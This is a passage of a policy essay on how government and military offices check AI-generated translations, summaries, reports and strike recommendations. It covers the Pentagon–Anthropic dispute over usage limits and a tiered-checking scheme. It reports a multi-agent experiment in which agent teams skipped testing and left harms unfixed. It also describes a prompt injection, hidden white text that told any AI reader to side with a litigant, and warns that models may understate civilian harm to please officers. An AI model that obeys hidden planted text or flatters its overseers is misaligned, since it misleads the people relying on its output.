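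An approval needs to apply to one specific version of a text, because an uncorrected version can be used even after a successful check. In another case Hopkins describes, a Florida lawyer said he had removed fabricated legal authorities from an AI draft, but the uncorrected draft still reached the court.

Auditors are more independent, but they may use the same software as the people they audit. Graham reports that the inspector general for veterans' affairs uses Copilot Chat to review even physical observations from inspections. If an auditor's tool and a department's tool leave out the same passage, the audit will miss the omission.

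### Can another model do the checking?

A second model is cheap and fast, so many offices will want one AI agent to write and another to review. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that this arrangement can work badly. They compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders who each wrote one part of a program.

In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between them. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams of agents than for software written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two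 other Claude models and 5 points or less for the last two.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software and less likely to fix a harm when they found one. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, whether each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any part, and have the manager write down the safety goals.

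All the agents were Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. Writing software also differs from checking translations, and in a second task, recommending news articles, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points. But the result is a good reason not to count four agents as four checks. If one agent translates, another summarises, a third writes the briefing and a fourth reviews it, each may look only at its own step. One checker, preferably a person who can read the original message, should compare it with the final briefing.

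### Less money for testing

The Pentagon's independent test office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association reports that the 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate's draft defence bill would add to its duties by requiring it to test AI systems against adversaries who adapt.

The Pentagon has also stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon says cuts to the testing office will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a watchdog's finding that staff cuts had already let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive.

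That finding is about weapons, and nobody has shown that the cuts led to a bad translation. But the Pentagon's AI specialists are short-staffed too. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

Testing translation tools costs much less than testing missiles, so a shortage of money is a poor excuse for not doing it. To show that serious errors affect fewer than 1% of short messages in each of ten languages, linguists would have to check at least 2,990 translations in total and find no serious errors. At two minutes each, that would take about 100 hours. Repeating the test for a new model every month would take 1,200 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job, although several linguists would have to share the work because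 no one linguist knows all ten languages.

### AI-written reports to Congress

Congress depends heavily on what the Pentagon tells it, and Pentagon officials now use GenAI.mil to write some of their reports to Congress. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, encourages staff to use the platform, according to Hale.

Many of these reports are probably routine, and a good draft that an official has checked does no harm. The danger is greatest when Congress has asked about a problem. Suppose a committee wants to know how often a translation tool fails, and an officer has GenAI.mil summarise reports from 12 units. If the summary leaves out the unit with the worst results, the committee's staff can't tell, because they haven't seen the reports. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by saying which parts of a report software drafted, listing the sources and letting the committee inspect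 them.

*Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the senior minority-party members of two House committees requested a closed briefing on AI in military operations, covering document retention, supplier contracts and cybersecurity. Document retention is the right thing to ask about, but minority members usually can't force officials to answer, and the public learns little from a closed briefing.

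### May a supplier restrict military use?

A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers do. The Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have long disputed whether a supplier may act on that knowledge by limiting military use of its model.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over restrictions on Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving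 some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence contracts. Claude was still part of Maven when the war with Iran began on 28 February.

The Pentagon argued that commanders can't depend on a supplier's permission in war. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. He also warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of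 a system that a mission depends on.

Anthropic argued that Claude isn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that existing law doesn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At the appeal hearing, its lawyer said the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

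The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had misused the procurement law it relied on. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, so its restrictions existed only in the contract.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the vote was 2–1 and that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's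 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

The outcome of the dispute over Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon matters less for language outputs than the publicity suggests. The policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, and its limit on autonomous warfare probably didn't cover a strike that software recommends and an officer approves. Even if Anthropic had won completely, nobody would have been required to check a translation. The supplier couldn't check it either, because it sees neither the message nor the output.

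The Pentagon is right that a supplier is badly placed to approve individual operations. But a supplier can say before the sale what its model does badly, and it may decline to sell for a use it considers unsafe. Buyers would gain more from contracts that require the supplier to disclose error rates by language and task, disclose known weaknesses, and give notice of each new version.

### What reformers propose

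Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the most detailed proposals, in a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems and to name one accountable person for each attack in which AI generates targets or recommends force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage. The Pentagon would keep logs and the model's written reasoning, and lawyers would review the systems the way they review new weapons.

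Naming one responsible person is a good idea if that person can stop the attack. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, the safety lead was responsible for the whole system and had authority over it.

Reviewing every target at every stage would require a lot of staff time. If software proposes 300 targets a day and each gets a 20-minute review at each of five stages, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, enough to occupy more than 60 analysts on eight-hour shifts. The Pentagon would have to hire many more analysts or, more sensibly, accept fewer proposals.

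Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose more testing, reliability standards for purchases, and training for commanders as well as operators. They warn that models may produce the answers officers want, for instance by understating civilian harm, and that staff who keep deferring to software may lose the skill to assess a target themselves. Both problems would weaken the human check over time, so an office would need to retest its reviewers.

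*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, calls on lawmakers to use the 2027 defence bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. The main advantage of a statute is that the Pentagon's new board can't waive it.

For ordinary staff work, *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* (DeLaCerda, 2024) suggests a simpler rule. Writers who use generative AI would disclose it, certify that a human had verified the generated text, cite each generated passage, and leave out anything they couldn't confirm from another source. DeLaCerda, an Air Force lawyer, gives this job to the people who prepare a document because, he says, a unit couldn't function if every reader had to inspect every document for AI text.

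This rule would suit reports to Congress well. It works less well for translations, because they can only be confirmed against the original, which the writer may not be able to read. People can also start signing a standard certificate out of habit, without checking anything. The certificate would mean more if it named who did the check and what they compared.

Hopkins would require offices to show that reviewers can catch realistic errors under normal working conditions. He also wants reviewers to know when a file contains text that only the software can read. In one American case, a litigant used white text on a white background to tell any AI reading the document to agree with him. A reviewer who sees only the printed page could not see that text.

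### Matching the check to the stakes

These proposals mostly don't say which outputs can do with less checking. Canada's directive grades whole systems by their impact, but the same tool can write a harmless sentence and a dangerous one. An office could instead grade each use in four steps:

1. Identify the worst realistic result if the output is wrong.
2. Ask whether someone could discover and correct the mistake before that harm happens.
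3. Choose the check from those two answers.
4. Use the time available only to decide what to do if nobody can finish the check.

The fourth step stops an office from lowering its standards by taking on too much work.

| | Routine letter | Asylum summary | Intelligence translation | Strike recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst realistic result | Confusion or a short delay | Return to torture | Depends on its use | Deaths of civilians |
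| Can someone correct it in time? | Usually | Sometimes, on appeal | Until someone acts on it | Not after the strike |
| Time available | Hours or days | Weeks | Minutes to days | Days for most fixed sites, minutes in an emergency |
| Check before use | Software compares names, dates and amounts with the file | Claimant and caseworker compare it with the transcript | Linguist checks any message that supports a serious decision | Linguist, analyst with fresh evidence, lawyer and a named commander |
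| If nobody can finish the check | Send a short standard letter | Postpone the decision | Label it as unverified | Don't strike, except to stop an imminent attack |
| Check afterwards | Small sample | Independent audit | Audit by language and dialect | Review of every strike |

A letter confirming an appointment needs no individual human review, although the Interior Department requires a stricter check for AI text in official documents. How strictly a letter is checked has to depend on its content. A letter that gives the deadline for an appeal looks just as routine, but an official should check the date because a wrong one could make someone lose her case.

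The Home Office could send the claimant the summary with the transcript and allow two weeks for corrections. Some claimants have no lawyer or can't read English, so the caseworker would still have to read the full transcript before refusing a claim. If half of 10,000 claims were likely to be refused and the full reading used up the 23 minutes saved on each, the office would lose half its savings and keep about 1,900 hours. Giving up that time seems reasonable when a mistake could send someone back to be tortured.

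Suppose software translates 300 messages a day. A second model translates the same messages, and its versions differ in substance on 30. A linguist checks those 30, 15 random messages from the rest, and five that analysts want to cite in target briefings. At two minutes each, this takes 100 minutes instead of the 600 needed to check everything. Checking random messages can catch mistakes that both models make. Analysts could still read unchecked translations as background, but could not use one as evidence for a strike until a linguist had seen it. Under this rule, the message about the trucks would have gone to a linguist before the briefing, and she would have restored the missing reference to the cousin and the word "might".

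Before a strike, an analyst should check the recommendation against newer evidence, such as a recent image, as well as the database, because at Minab the database itself was wrong. The commander should see the date of the oldest record that the recommendation depends on. The exception for imminent attacks should be narrow. It would cover a launcher that is about to fire at a town, but not a building that planners have had on a list for years.

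### The case for lighter checks

The strongest military argument against slow checks is that an enemy won't wait. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer has answered calls for slower AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." Slow checks could have an effect similar to disarmament, since an accurate translation that reveals an ambush is useless if it arrives after the attack. Critics see that speed as the danger, and at a Washington hearing in September they warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to confirm what it produces (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

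Both points are right, but about different targets. A vehicle may be gone in ten minutes, but planners can check most fixed sites, such as schools, before a war starts. Speed also helps only if the information is right. An army that bombs the wrong building wastes a missile, kills people for nothing and leaves the real target intact.

There is a good case for lighter checks in languages where tests show that software is more accurate than linguists. People make mistakes in both asylum decisions and translation, and requiring a tired linguist to redo the software's work could add errors. This case doesn't extend to dialects that nobody has tested, and a new model shouldn't get lighter checks until it has passed the same tests.

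Delay also harms people. An asylum claimant with a strong case waits longer if caseworkers spend time on unnecessary checks. The scheme therefore requires a full reading before refusals rather than before every decision. Some mistaken grants will get through as a result, and an audit can estimate how many.

The argument from cost is easiest to test with numbers. The time an office spends to catch one faulty output is:

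**Minutes per fault caught = minutes per check ÷ (share of outputs that are faulty × detection rate)**

Suppose reviewers notice 60% of faults. If 1% of letters are faulty and each check takes one minute, staff spend nearly three hours to catch one faulty letter. A phone call could probably fix it in ten minutes, so checking every letter is a waste of time. If 5% of asylum summaries are faulty and each check takes 23 minutes, catching one takes about 13 hours. If one strike recommendation in 200 is wrong and each check takes an hour, catching one takes about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of an analyst's time. Checking strike recommendations takes by far the most time per fault caught, but it is the easiest to justify because each catch stops an attack on the wrong place.

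Strict rules for everything can also backfire. If an office demands a full review of every appointment letter, some staff will presumably paste the letter into a private chatbot without telling anyone. Light checks on low-risk text make it easier to keep people on approved tools, which store the records needed in serious cases.
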